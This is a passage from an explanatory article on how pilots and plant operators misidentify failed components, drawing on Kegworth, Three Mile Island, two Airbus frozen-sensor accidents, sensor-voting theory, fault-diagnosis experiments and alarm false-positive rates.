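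A fall that large is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in crews' performance. It is also hard to reconcile with the 1998 finding of a constant rate, unless most of the improvement came after the earlier data ended. The FAA review suggests that training campaigns in the 1990s and around 2000 helped, and that their effect faded as new pilots replaced those who had seen the material. The timing is consistent with this, but better reporting could have produced part of the fall. An overrun is hard to miss, but a bang that a crew handled correctly may have gone unrecorded in the 1980s. If airlines later reported more of these, the ratio would drop even if pilots behaved as before.

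Rejected take-offs are also an imperfect guide to wrong shutdowns. A pilot who rejects a take-off closes all the throttles, so he does not need to know which engine has failed. Crews could have become much better at continuing a take-off after a loud bang without getting better at identifying the failed engine.

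## Why indications may not show which component has failed

Pilots can tell which engine has failed only from an indication that depends on which engine it is. Many of the most noticeable symptoms are the same whichever engine fails, because they reach the cockpit through parts of the aircraft that the engines share.

### Shared and masked symptoms

Vibration from a damaged fan travels through the engine, wing and fuselage to the pilots' seats, where it can feel much the same whichever engine produced it. Bangs spread in a similar way, and fumes from either engine can enter the ducts that supply the cabin. The Kegworth crew had to interpret both shuddering and fumes.

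The weakness of such a symptom can be written in terms of odds. If L means that the left engine has failed, R that the right one has, and S is the symptom, then

P(L | S) / P(R | S) = [P(S | L) / P(S | R)] × [P(L) / P(R)].

If shuddering (S) is equally likely whether the left engine (L) or the right engine (R) is damaged, P(S | L) / P(S | R) equals 1. Even violent shuddering then does not change the odds of which engine is damaged.

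Sallee and Gibbons found that pilots' training concentrated on a complete loss of thrust from one engine at the worst moment of take-off. In that case the working engine pushes the nose towards the dead one, so the pilot can tell which side has failed. Pilots were most likely to respond wrongly to malfunctions with loud noise and vibration, cues that many simulators reproduced inaccurately or not at all. A pilot could therefore practise engine failures for years and always have a directional cue that a surging engine may not give.

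Automation can also remove the directional cue. When an engine gradually loses thrust in cruise, the aircraft would normally slow down and start to turn. But an autothrottle that holds a target speed adds power, and the autopilot moves the controls to hold the heading, so the crew may notice neither change. A stuck throttle can be even more confusing. If one throttle jams at high power during a descent, the autothrottle may pull the other one further back to keep the speed down, so the healthy engine has the unusual readings. This may help explain why three of the 27 wrong-engine events in the jet data involved stuck throttles.

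An engine may also recover from a surge before the pilot checks the instruments. The exhaust temperature rises during a surge because less air flows through the engine while fuel continues to burn, but a quick recovery can keep the temperature below its limit. A pilot who hears a bang and looks down a few seconds later may then find normal readings for both engines.

Sallee and Gibbons found no clear evidence linking the standard of engine-failure indications to the likelihood of a crew error. They also found no human-factors method that could establish such a link, so it remains unclear whether better engine instruments would prevent many wrong shutdowns. They recommended more research and a review of the instrument requirements.

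### Indicators that show something else

Some indicators point to a particular component but measure something other than its condition. The ignition light that misled the captain near Raleigh-Durham in 1994 was meant to show that an automatic recovery function had activated. American investigators considered recommending that future aircraft have a "clear and unambiguous indication of engine failure", but left this out of their final report.

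At Three Mile Island, operators misread two indications and then cut back the plant's emergency cooling. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

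A lamp on the control panel went out when the valve lost the electrical power that had opened it, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut. But the lamp showed only the command sent to the valve, and no instrument in the control room directly showed the valve's position.

The water-level gauge misled them in a different way. It measured the level in the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam controls the cooling system's pressure. When the rest of the system is full of liquid, a high level in this tank means there is plenty of coolant. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, and as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system was losing coolant. The gauge showed the tank's level correctly, but no instrument measured the water level over the reactor core.

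About two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced in roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The operators had been taught not to fill the pressuriser completely, because they would lose normal control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators stopped one and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A valve had failed, but the operators misdiagnosed the problem and cut back the pumps that were making up for the leak. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the staff had left the emergency cooling on during its early stages.

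Some readings did not fit the operators' diagnosis. The pressure was low, which is hard to explain in a system with too much water, and the pipe leading out of the relief valve was hot. But one of the valves feeding that pipe had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high temperatures there. The gauge for the tank that collected the escaping coolant was on a panel behind the main controls, and the operators also had more than a hundred alarms to deal with.

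The lamp and the level gauge also appeared to support each other. The lamp suggested that the valve was closed, so there was no leak, and the gauge suggested that the pressuriser was full, so there was no shortage of water. Two instruments can therefore agree and still lead an operator to the wrong conclusion if each measures something slightly different from what the operator needs to know.

### How many readings are needed to locate a fault

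Even when every indicator measures the right thing, the operator may have too few of them to identify the failed component. Two readings of the same quantity can reveal a fault, but the operator needs a third to locate it, and can safely trust the majority only if no more than one sensor has failed.

A satellite navigation receiver has to work out its three position coordinates and the error in its own clock. Each satellite supplies one equation, so four satellites are enough to calculate these four unknowns. However, four satellites cannot reveal a fault, because some combination of position and clock error will normally fit any four signals, even if one of them is false.

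With a fifth satellite, a false signal will normally make the equations inconsistent, so the receiver can detect the fault. It cannot tell which satellite is faulty, because leaving out any one of the five gives four signals that fit perfectly. With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn. The remaining five signals agree if the omitted satellite is the faulty one, and normally disagree if it is not, because the false signal is still among them.

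| Task | Unknowns | Readings for an answer | Readings to detect one fault | Readings to locate one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure one quantity, such as airspeed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Find position and clock error by satellite | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In general, a system with m unknowns needs m + 1 readings to detect a single fault and m + 2 to locate it. These are minimums, because small errors in healthy readings can hide a fault, and satellites bunched together in the sky may not provide enough independent information. A reading of a different kind can count towards the total. For example, many aircraft receivers use the height from a barometric altimeter in place of one satellite.

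A pilot can identify a failing engine more easily than a faulty sensor in a disagreeing pair, because each engine has its own normal range. A vibration reading at the top of the gauge is abnormal whatever the other engine is doing. But when both engines' readings are within their normal ranges, the pilot can judge them only by comparing the engines. If one engine is slightly hotter than the other, the difference alone does not show whether the first is too hot or the second too cool.

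### When components test one another

In some systems, components check each other directly, so a faulty component can wrongly report that a healthy one has failed. Preparata, Metze and Chien analysed this problem for computers with several processors in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1967). In their model, each unit tests certain others and reports a pass or a fail. Healthy units always report correctly, but faulty ones may report either result, whatever the condition of the unit they test.

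Suppose that units A and B test each other and that exactly one is faulty. If each reports that the other has failed, either A is faulty and B's report is correct, or the reverse is true, and the reports don't show which. If B reports that A has failed but A reports that B is working, however, the faulty unit must be A, because a healthy A would have reported a fault in B.

With three units arranged in a ring, A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. The table lists the possible results when at most one unit is faulty.

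| Faulty unit | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Pass or fail | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |

No combination of results fits more than one row, so the results always identify the faulty unit.

Preparata, Metze and Chien showed that locating up to t faulty units from one round of tests requires at least 2t + 1 units, each tested by at least t others. With only 2t units, there could be two groups of t in which every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. The results would be the same whichever group was entirely faulty. The simplest example is two units that fail each other.

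The second condition matters because faulty testers can hide the state of the unit they test. If fewer than t units test unit U and all of them are faulty, their reports cannot show whether U is healthy. U could also be faulty, with its own reports happening to look correct, and the total number of faults would still not exceed t.

Both conditions are necessary, but they are not always sufficient. If A and B test each other and A also tests C, both conditions are met, because there are three units and each has a tester. But A and B can still each report that the other has failed, and C tests neither of them, so it cannot show which one has. The two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other.

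*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies this theory to the software that self-driving cars use to detect obstacles. One of its methods searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the test results. This makes sense when faults are rare and independent, because one fault is then much more likely than two.

The same preference for the smallest explanation can pick out the wrong unit when two have failed. Suppose A and B are both faulty in the ring of three. A passes B, B fails C, and C correctly fails A. These results match the bottom row of the table, where C is the only faulty unit, even though C is the only healthy unit in this case.

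### Common-cause failure and the vote

If failures are independent, two sensors will rarely fail on the same flight. With three sensors and the failure probability used earlier, q = 0.0001, the chance that some pair fails is about

3q² = 3 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000003,

or three in a hundred million. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as ice, disables two of them together with a probability of one in a million. That is only a hundredth of the chance that any given sensor fails, but it is about 33 times the chance of an independent double failure. As before, the figures are only an illustration.

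A shared cause can also make the faulty readings agree. Two sensors that fail independently often give different false values, so all three readings conflict and the computers can at least detect the problem. But if two sensors freeze at about the same time, in the same airflow, they are likely to stop at nearly the same value. As soon as conditions change, the healthy sensor is the one that disagrees with the other two.

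This happened on two Airbus aircraft six years apart. Both had three small vanes on the fuselage to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. Each vane sends its reading to an air data unit, which passes it to the flight control computers. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers have a protection function that prevents the angle from getting that large.

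### XL Airways Germany 888T

An Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France on 27 November 2008 for a series of checks before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. It crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011), two of the bureau's investigators, traced the sensor failure to work done on the ground. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the vanes. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise. Albright (2016) reproduces the official findings, which put the freezing between 15:04 and 15:06. Sensor 1 stopped at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 3.8 degrees. The system did not warn the crew that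 the sensors had stopped.

The aircraft's computers estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two estimates no longer matched, and a secondary display showed a message to check the gross weight. The crew did not notice it. Even if they had, they would have learned only that the weights disagreed, not that two vanes had frozen.

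The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate that the protection would prevent a stall. The protection could not activate because the measured angle stayed the same while the true angle increased. The speed scale on each pilot's main display marks the speeds at which the protection should take effect. With the measured angle frozen, these marks were too low, and they moved further down the scale in proportion to the airspeed as the aircraft slowed. The pilots kept waiting for the protection to activate.

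Sensor 3, which was still working, triggered the stall warning at 99 knots and a height of about 2,900 feet. The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to its full nose-up position. He did not reset it, and the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

The computers eventually rejected air data because the airspeed readings diverged, not because they had detected the frozen vanes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft's violent pitching and rolling after the stall caused the divergence. The flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data units and switched to direct law, a basic mode in which the pilots must trim the aircraft themselves. A message to do so appeared, but nobody reacted to it. The official findings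 do not mention an earlier rejection of sensor 3 alone.

### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, two vanes again froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 that was climbing away from Bilbao in northern Spain with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the values from sensors 1 and 2 became constant at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees about eight minutes after take-off.

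This time the false angle activated the protection when the aircraft did not need it. The protection begins at a threshold angle that decreases as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. During the climb, the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen angle of about 4.5 degrees that the computers were using. The commander noticed that the speed mark for the protection was rising unusually fast on his display.

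The autopilot had delayed the effect because, while it was engaged, the protection would take over only if the angle exceeded the threshold by a full degree. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot at 08:03:52, this margin disappeared and the computers immediately lowered the nose. He pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. The stick then had to stay more than halfway back to hold that height.

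At 08:04:54, the computers rejected air data unit 3, whose sensor was working. They compared each sensor's angle with the average of all three. If two sensors agree and the third differs from them by d, the third is 2d/3 from the average and the other two are each d/3 from it. As d grows, the third sensor therefore crosses the rejection limit first, whether it is faulty or the only one still working.

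The computers rejected sensor 3 about a minute after the descent began, so the rejection did not cause the descent. As long as the computers accepted sensors 1 and 2, they used only those two to calculate the angle. Sensor 3 served as a check on the others, and its correct reading would not have stopped the protection from activating even if the computers had kept accepting it.

The crew used the tables for pitch and engine power to check that their airspeed was correct, but they found no procedure that fitted the situation. A maintenance message then listed sensor 3 as faulty. The airline's technicians suggested by text message that the crew look up the three angles and switch off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off at 08:36. This was a mistake, and the maintenance message that encouraged it came from the same comparison that had rejected the healthy sensor. Nothing improved, so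 the crew switched the unit back on. The Kegworth pilots, by contrast, received false confirmation when the shuddering stopped after their shutdown.

The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the technicians at 08:11, but they did not tell the crew until 08:52 that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 might be enough. When the crew did so at 08:59, they no longer had to pull constantly on the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely.

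Switching off unit 2 left the flight control computers with only one unit that they accepted, because they had already rejected unit 3. They then switched to alternate law, a mode without this protection, but the crew's action had not restored a correct measurement to them. In December 2014, Airbus issued an emergency procedure that used the same effect by telling pilots to turn off two of the three units. The procedure stops the nose-down command without requiring the crew to find out which sensors have frozen.

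| | XL Airways Germany 888T | Lufthansa 1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensors | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Effect of the false angle | Protection did not activate when needed | Protection activated when not needed |
| What the computers rejected | All three air data units, after airspeed readings diverged in the stall | Unit 3, whose sensor was working |
| What the crew could see | A message about weight, speed marks that were too low, then a stall warning | A rapidly rising speed mark, a dropping nose, then a message naming sensor 3 |

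The XL flight also shows that a system need not follow the majority of its sensors for every purpose. Sensor 3 triggered the stall warning although the other two indicated a safe angle. A warning that any single sensor can trigger can still work when the other two fail, but it will also give a false alarm whenever one sensor fails with a high reading.

Comparing the three vanes with one another could not reveal the frozen pair, but each vane's own record might have. A vane that stays at exactly the same angle while the aircraft turns, levels off and changes speed is probably stuck. After an earlier problem on the larger A330, Airbus introduced software that checked each sensor's consistency or oscillation as well as comparing all three, according to *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, a notice from the Australian accident investigation bureau (ATSB). A test for oscillation would not catch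 a frozen vane, because it moves too little. However, airlines can search data from past flights for vanes that stay at the same angle. BFU received several such analyses, although they used different methods and BFU did not know all the details.

The frozen vanes on the Lufthansa aircraft would have been hard to identify after landing. The manufacturer examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that could explain the blockage.

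## How operators reason from symptoms to a component

To locate a fault, an operator needs good instruments and the judgement to decide where to look, how much weight to give each sign and when to stop looking. Bainbridge (1983), analysing the work that automation leaves to people, noted that an operator who takes over from an automatic system needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault before shutting anything down.

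### Matching symptoms and tracing the system

Rasmussen distinguished two strategies for finding a fault. In symptomatic search, the operator matches the symptoms to a fault they remember or have read about. In topographic search, the operator compares the system, part by part, with a template of how it normally behaves to narrow down where the fault is. Venkatasubramanian and Rengaswamy (2003) use this distinction to classify diagnosis methods in chemical engineering.

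People often use both learned associations between symptoms and faults and a mental model of how the system works. *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience* (Lancaster and Kolodner, 1987) gives the example of a car that cranks but will not start. A mechanic associates this symptom with the fuel, air intake and ignition systems, and a fuel problem in turn with a failed pump, an empty tank or a blocked line. The mechanic uses these associations to decide where to begin, then traces the inputs and outputs of the suspected parts using a mental model of the engine.

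Symptomatic search is fast and may need no tests, but it fails when two faults produce the same symptoms. Lancaster and Kolodner observed a student mechanic who blamed the starter motor when a car cranked slowly, but the real fault was a dead cell in the battery. Symptomatic search also fails when the operator has never seen the fault before, and it can mislead if the machine has changed since the operator learned the pattern.

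Topographic search can find a fault that nobody has seen before. Suppose a signal passes through 16 parts in a row and one of them is faulty. A test at the middle shows which half contains the fault, and three more tests, each halving what remains, locate the part. But the search depends on accurate tests and an accurate map. If each test is right 90% of the time, all four are right only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, and one early mistake sends the operator into the wrong half. The Kegworth captain reasoned topographically about the smoke, but his map was faulty because he was wrong about which engine supplied air to which part of the aircraft.

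A well-chosen test can separate faults that produce the same symptom. Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, describe a training simulator of a plant that distils alcohol. If one of its automatic controllers fails, the valve it operates stops moving, and a flow, level or temperature drifts outside its limits. A stuck valve has the same effect. The operator can tell the two faults apart by switching to manual control and trying to move the valve. If it moves, the controller is at fault. To identify a leak, the operator adds up the two streams leaving the column and checks whether the total is less than the feed.

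A pilot can tell which of two engines is failing by reducing power on each in turn, but the Kegworth crew did not finish this test.

### Experiments on fault finding

In *Human problem solving performance in a fault diagnosis task*, Rouse (1978) reported two experiments in which people searched for the fault in a network drawn on a display. Their performance fell further below the best possible as the network got larger. Participants seemed to rely more on brute force when the experimenter set the pace than when they worked at their own speed. A computer aid that did the bookkeeping substantially reduced mistaken diagnoses.

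Keeping track of good outputs as well as bad ones helps operators narrow down a fault. Suppose that parts A, B and C all feed part D, and that any part gives a good output only if it works and all its inputs are good. If D's output is bad, any of the four could be at fault. But if A and B also feed another part, E, whose output is good, then A and B must be working, and only C and D remain suspect. An operator who looks only at bad outputs will miss this and may test A and B unnecessarily, or blame one of them.

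Rouse's finding on pace is more relevant to wrong shutdowns than the finding on size, because a pilot with two engines has far fewer components that could be at fault to keep track of. The finding on pace suggests that hurried people may search differently as well as faster. However, Rouse's participants only had to find the fault, while a crew must also fly the aircraft.

Rouse, Rouse and Pellegrino then tried to work out which rules people were following. *A Rule-Based Model of Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis* (1980) modelled the choices of 118 people in one task and 36 in another as a ranked list of rules of thumb. The model matched somewhat over 90% of their choices.

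In *Human Pattern Recognition and Information Seeking in Simulated Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, Hunt (1981) gave 34 participants an average of 160 problems each over ten weeks. He used two simulations, an abstract network called TASK and a representation of specific equipment called FAULT. People who had computer help with TASK problems made fewer errors on FAULT problems, so they seem to have learned something general about how to search.

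Hunt's model selected between rules for recognising symptoms and rules for seeking information from the layout of the system. Georgia Institute of Technology's *Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks* (1982), a set of progress reports to the US Army, equates these with symptomatic and topographic search. The model matched participants' choice of rule about 70% of the time, but their exact action only 50% of the time. The gap makes sense because two people can apply the same rule to different parts. The results support Rasmussen's distinction between the two types of search as a description of behaviour, but a model can match people's choices without reproducing their reasoning.

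In *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving in a process control task*, Morris and Rouse (1985) asked what an operator needs to know. Participants ran PLANT, a simulated process in which fluid flows through tanks connected by valves. They had to maintain production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. All four groups received minimal instructions. One group also received procedures for running the plant, another received an explanation of the principles behind it, and a third received both.

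A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but they did not differ in how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. Those with procedures kept the plant more stable. In her thesis on the experiment, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), Morris concluded that training should include theory only sparingly, and that operators need help using the knowledge they already have.

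The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first, because failing to find an effect in one simulated plant is weak evidence that theory never helps. In a later study of another simulated process, operators who had learned how the system worked controlled it better than those trained on procedures, especially when faults were complex or unfamiliar. The procedure-trained operators did better on lower-priority tasks and suffered less from noise. A pilot under stress may therefore benefit more from a procedure than from theory, if a procedure exists for the fault.

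Lancaster and Kolodner had three student mechanics diagnose real cars. A college instructor put one fault at a time into each car, and an experimenter posing as a customer described the symptom. The novice correctly diagnosed one of four faults, a student at the start of his second year three of six, and a student near the end of the course three of four. However, the novice found a dead battery cell that the second-year student missed. The two more experienced students considered more possible causes per car than the novice did. The most advanced student first settled on a subsystem and then looked for a part within it, while the novice was as likely to start with a single part as with a whole system. Because there was only one student at each level, individual talent could explain these differences as well as experience does.

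Diagnosis serves a different purpose in these studies than in an engine failure. Rasmussen (1991, *Diagnostic reasoning in action*) observed that a maintenance technician diagnoses a fault to find its root cause, whereas diagnosis in a hazardous process plant is part of controlling the disturbance. The tasks with abstract networks and cars resemble maintenance. PLANT is closer to an operator's job because the process keeps running while the participant thinks. Jelsma and Bijlstra accept that such simple simulations may give less valid results, and report a suggestion that researchers use them mainly to screen ideas before testing those ideas in more realistic settings.

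### How wrong beliefs about cues add up

A pilot usually has to combine several signs, and may misjudge how much each one reveals. The odds formula introduced earlier can show the effect. The example below uses invented figures and simplifies what happened at Kegworth.

Suppose a pilot starts with even odds on which engine has failed. There is smoke, which he believes is four times as likely if the fault is in the right engine. He throttles that engine back, and the shuddering stops. He believes that this relief is nine times as likely if the right engine was at fault. His odds on the right engine are now

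1 × 4 × 9 = 36 to 1,

which is a probability of 36/37, or 97%.

The pilot has multiplied correctly, but his beliefs about the cues are wrong. If smoke is equally likely from either engine, and the shuddering would have stopped anyway, both ratios should be 1. The odds then stay even, so he is 97% sure of something that has a 50% chance of being true.

Suppose there is also a vibration gauge that nobody has read. Its reading is 50 times as likely if the left engine is at fault as if the right one is. On its own, the reading would put the probability that the right engine is at fault at 1/51, or 2%. If the pilot reads the gauge but keeps his two false beliefs, his odds that the right engine is at fault become 36 to 50, a probability of 42%.

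| Evidence the pilot uses | Odds, right to left | Belief that the right engine is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Smoke | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Smoke and relief | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Vibration gauge only | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Smoke, relief and vibration gauge | 36 to 50 | 42% |

Reading the gauge would therefore help a great deal, since 42% is far too low to justify a shutdown. But the pilot would still be undecided, even though the gauge reading on its own would have settled which engine was failing. To lower his belief that it was the right engine to 5%, the reading would have to favour the left one by 684 to 1.

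The effect also depends on how far the pilot trusts the gauge. If he thinks vibration gauges are unreliable and gives this one a ratio of only 5 to 1, his odds still favor the wrong engine by 36 to 5, or 88%. So a pilot can take the best available instrument's reading into account and still shut down the wrong engine.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each cue adds separate information once it is known which engine failed, but cues with a common source do not. When an engine stops surging, for example, the noise and the shuddering stop together. A pilot who counted this one event twice, as two cues each favouring the right engine by 9 to 1, would reach odds of 324 to 1 after including the smoke, or a probability of 99.7%.

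### False confirmation

The 9 to 1 ratio for relief compares two probabilities. Suppose the pilot thinks the shuddering would stop 90% of the time if he throttled back the faulty engine, but only 10% of the time, by coincidence, if he throttled back the healthy one. Dividing 90% by 10% gives 9.

Pilots are likely to misjudge the second probability. Many engines recover from a surge without help, and a crew in an emergency often does several things at once. If one of the other actions stops the symptom, the timing will look just as convincing. At Kegworth, the crew disengaged the autothrottle just before closing the right throttle, and disengaging it probably allowed the left engine to settle.

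The next table keeps the first probability at 90% and varies the second.

| Chance that the symptom stops even though the left engine is at fault | Ratio favouring the right engine | Belief after relief alone | Belief after smoke and relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 30% | 3 to 1 | 75% | 92% |
| 45% | 2 to 1 | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% |

If a symptom often goes away by itself, its disappearance after an operator shuts down a component is weak evidence that the component was failing. A pilot with little experience of real engine malfunctions can't easily estimate how often symptoms go away by themselves, and may learn the wrong answer from simulators. Sallee and Gibbons warned that unrealistic simulated malfunctions can be "negative training". If a simulated engine always shakes until the pilot shuts it down, the pilot will learn that when the shaking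 stops after a shutdown, the right engine was shut down.

Restoring power would give the pilot a second, more revealing observation. Suppose the shuddering would return 90% of the time if the right engine were at fault, and only 10% of the time if it were not. If the shuddering does not return, the ratio is 10% to 90%, or 1 to 9, which cancels the evidence from its having stopped earlier. The pilot's odds drop from 36 to 1 back to 4 to 1, leaving only the smoke in favour of the right engine. In practice, a pilot who has just stopped a violent vibration has an obvious reason not to risk starting it again.

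False confirmation also makes the pilot less likely to see the cue that could correct the error, because someone who is 97% sure of the fault has less reason to read another gauge than someone who is 50% sure.

### The comparison that a shutdown removes

While two engines run at the same power, pilots can judge each by comparing it with the other. Shutting one down removes that comparison, so the left engine's raised temperature at Kegworth no longer stood out.

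After a pilot shuts down an engine, its readings are little evidence of whether it was faulty, because oil pressure, temperature and speed fall either way. A damaged fan may also keep turning in the airflow and shaking the aircraft, so if some vibration continues, the pilot can blame the stopped engine for it.

The load on the component left running usually changes too. After an operator switches off one of two pumps that share a load, the other may have to deliver the whole flow. If it then runs hotter or vibrates more, the operator can reasonably blame the extra work, even if that pump is the faulty one. A lighter load can also mislead the operator, because a damaged component may run smoothly until the load increases, as at Kegworth.

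After an operator shuts down the wrong engine, a vibration gauge at its maximum or a fire warning still points to the one that is running. But the operator now has a second reason to doubt these signs, because accepting them means admitting that the only working component is the damaged one.

### Bias and reasonable inference

Investigators often explain a wrong diagnosis by naming a bias, such as attention to the most striking cue or reluctance to give up a first idea. Critics usually object that investigators can see which cues mattered because they already know which component failed. The operator had to judge the same cues without that knowledge, using reasoning that may have worked on every earlier occasion.

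Accident files leave out the cases where crews identified the correct engine, so even a rule of thumb that nearly always works will look like a bias. Sallee and Gibbons concluded that crews recognise and appropriately handle the vast majority of engine malfunctions.

A fairer test, based on the odds calculation, is to ask how much weight an operator with the same training should have given each cue without knowing the outcome. If the operator weighed the cues reasonably given that training, the fault lies largely in the teaching or the design, whereas "bias" better describes a case where the operator ignored a cue they had seen and understood.

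The evidence for salience, the pull of the most striking cue, comes mainly from the 22 jet events in which crews reacted to one or two prominent signs without combining them with the rest. A bang or a yaw deserves immediate attention because it often means something serious has happened, but it is a mistake to identify the failed engine from a bang alone. We cannot tell from these events whether the crews made this mistake or had no time to look further.

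People also form hypotheses early. The students in Lancaster and Kolodner's study named possible faults immediately after hearing the symptom, before testing any of them. People need a hypothesis to choose which test to run, so this is hard to call an error. The more experienced students kept more possibilities open, which suggests that the danger is in stopping at the first idea. At Kegworth, the first officer began to name one engine, then named the other within seconds, and neither pilot treated his answer as a guess that still needed testing.

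Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief, or to give such evidence too much weight. Throttling back a suspected engine is a fair test, even if the pilot may appear to be seeking support, because continued shuddering would count against the belief. At Kegworth, the crew gave too much weight to the fact that the shuddering stopped, but most people who did not know about the autothrottle would have done the same.

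The 1985 crew described earlier are a better candidate. They brought the left engine to idle, and the shuddering continued. On the probabilities used above, this should have lowered their belief that the left engine was at fault from 50% to 10%, yet they shut it down. However, they may have thought that a badly damaged engine would still shake at idle, in which case the continued shuddering was little evidence either way.

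Fixation means failing to revise a diagnosis as new evidence arrives. Human performance researchers Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three forms in 1990. Some operators persist with one explanation and repeat the same checks or actions, although nothing improves. Others jump between many explanations but never consider the correct one. Still others treat the situation as normal despite several signs that it is not. The Kegworth crew came closest to this last form after the shutdown, when they believed they had dealt with the fault.

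In 1989, Moray and Rotenberg recorded the eye movements and control actions of people running a simulated heating plant. Participants tended to deal with one fault at a time and neglected a second fault elsewhere while they worked on the first. It is therefore plausible that a crew following procedures for the engine they suspect would pay less attention to the other one. The experiment does not reproduce a wrong shutdown, however, because a crew that misdiagnoses an engine has only one real fault to find.

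Working on one problem at a time can also be sensible. Switching between problems takes time and can cause mistakes, and an operator who reconsidered every diagnosis at each odd reading would struggle to finish a procedure. Whether it was unreasonable to stick with a diagnosis depends on how the contrary evidence looked to the operator. At Three Mile Island, a hot pipe was evidence of a leak, but the operators had an ordinary explanation for the heat.

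Labels such as "fixation" describe an error without explaining it. In a literature review on the causes of operator error, the NRC separated failures to notice from failures to understand and to decide. For each, it identified immediate causes, the mental mechanisms behind them and the conditions that affect those mechanisms. Two crews that keep the same wrong diagnosis might therefore need different remedies if one missed the contrary reading and the other saw it but explained it away.

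Operators who reason correctly can still hold wrong beliefs about cues because of habits carried over from an earlier machine. Psychologists call this carryover negative transfer. Sallee and Gibbons found various opportunities for pilots who change aircraft types to carry over behaviour that no longer fits, and recommended that the industry identify and publicise such cases. They did not measure how often negative transfer leads to a wrong shutdown.

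The Kegworth captain carried over his beliefs about cabin air and vibration gauges from earlier aircraft. He may have given smoke a weight that was about right for those aircraft but far too high for the new one, and given the vibration gauge too little. Pilots need to know which cues mean something different in a new aircraft, but telling them to distrust their experience would probably do more harm than good, because most of it is still useful.

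## How alarms help and mislead diagnosis

Operators can come to distrust alarms, as the Kegworth captain distrusted vibration gauges. Their distrust is often reasonable, because when faults are rare, most alerts from even an accurate alarm are false.

### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

A simple alarm compares a continuous measurement, such as vibration, with a threshold and sounds when the measurement exceeds it. Healthy components sometimes give high readings and failing ones sometimes give low readings, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. If the designer lowers the threshold, the alarm misses fewer faults but sounds more often for healthy equipment. Raising it does the opposite. The best setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Ugarov (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, notes that designers have little guidance beyond the assumption that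 people mind missed faults and false alarms equally.

Suppose that a component is faulty in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm sounds for 99% of faulty components (its sensitivity) and, wrongly, for 1% of healthy ones. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, which produce 99 true alarms, and 99,900 healthy checks, which produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value, is

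99 / (99 + 999) = 9%.

The next table shows what happens if the designer moves this alarm's threshold. It assumes that healthy and faulty readings each follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| False-alarm rate in healthy checks | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Faults missed, out of 100 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 6 | 49% |
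| 0.01% | 10 | 18 | 89% |

The designer would have to let the alarm miss 18 faults in every 100 to make about nine in ten alarms true. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. More reliable components lower this value further. If faults become ten times rarer and the alarm stays at its original setting, only 1% of its alarms will be true.

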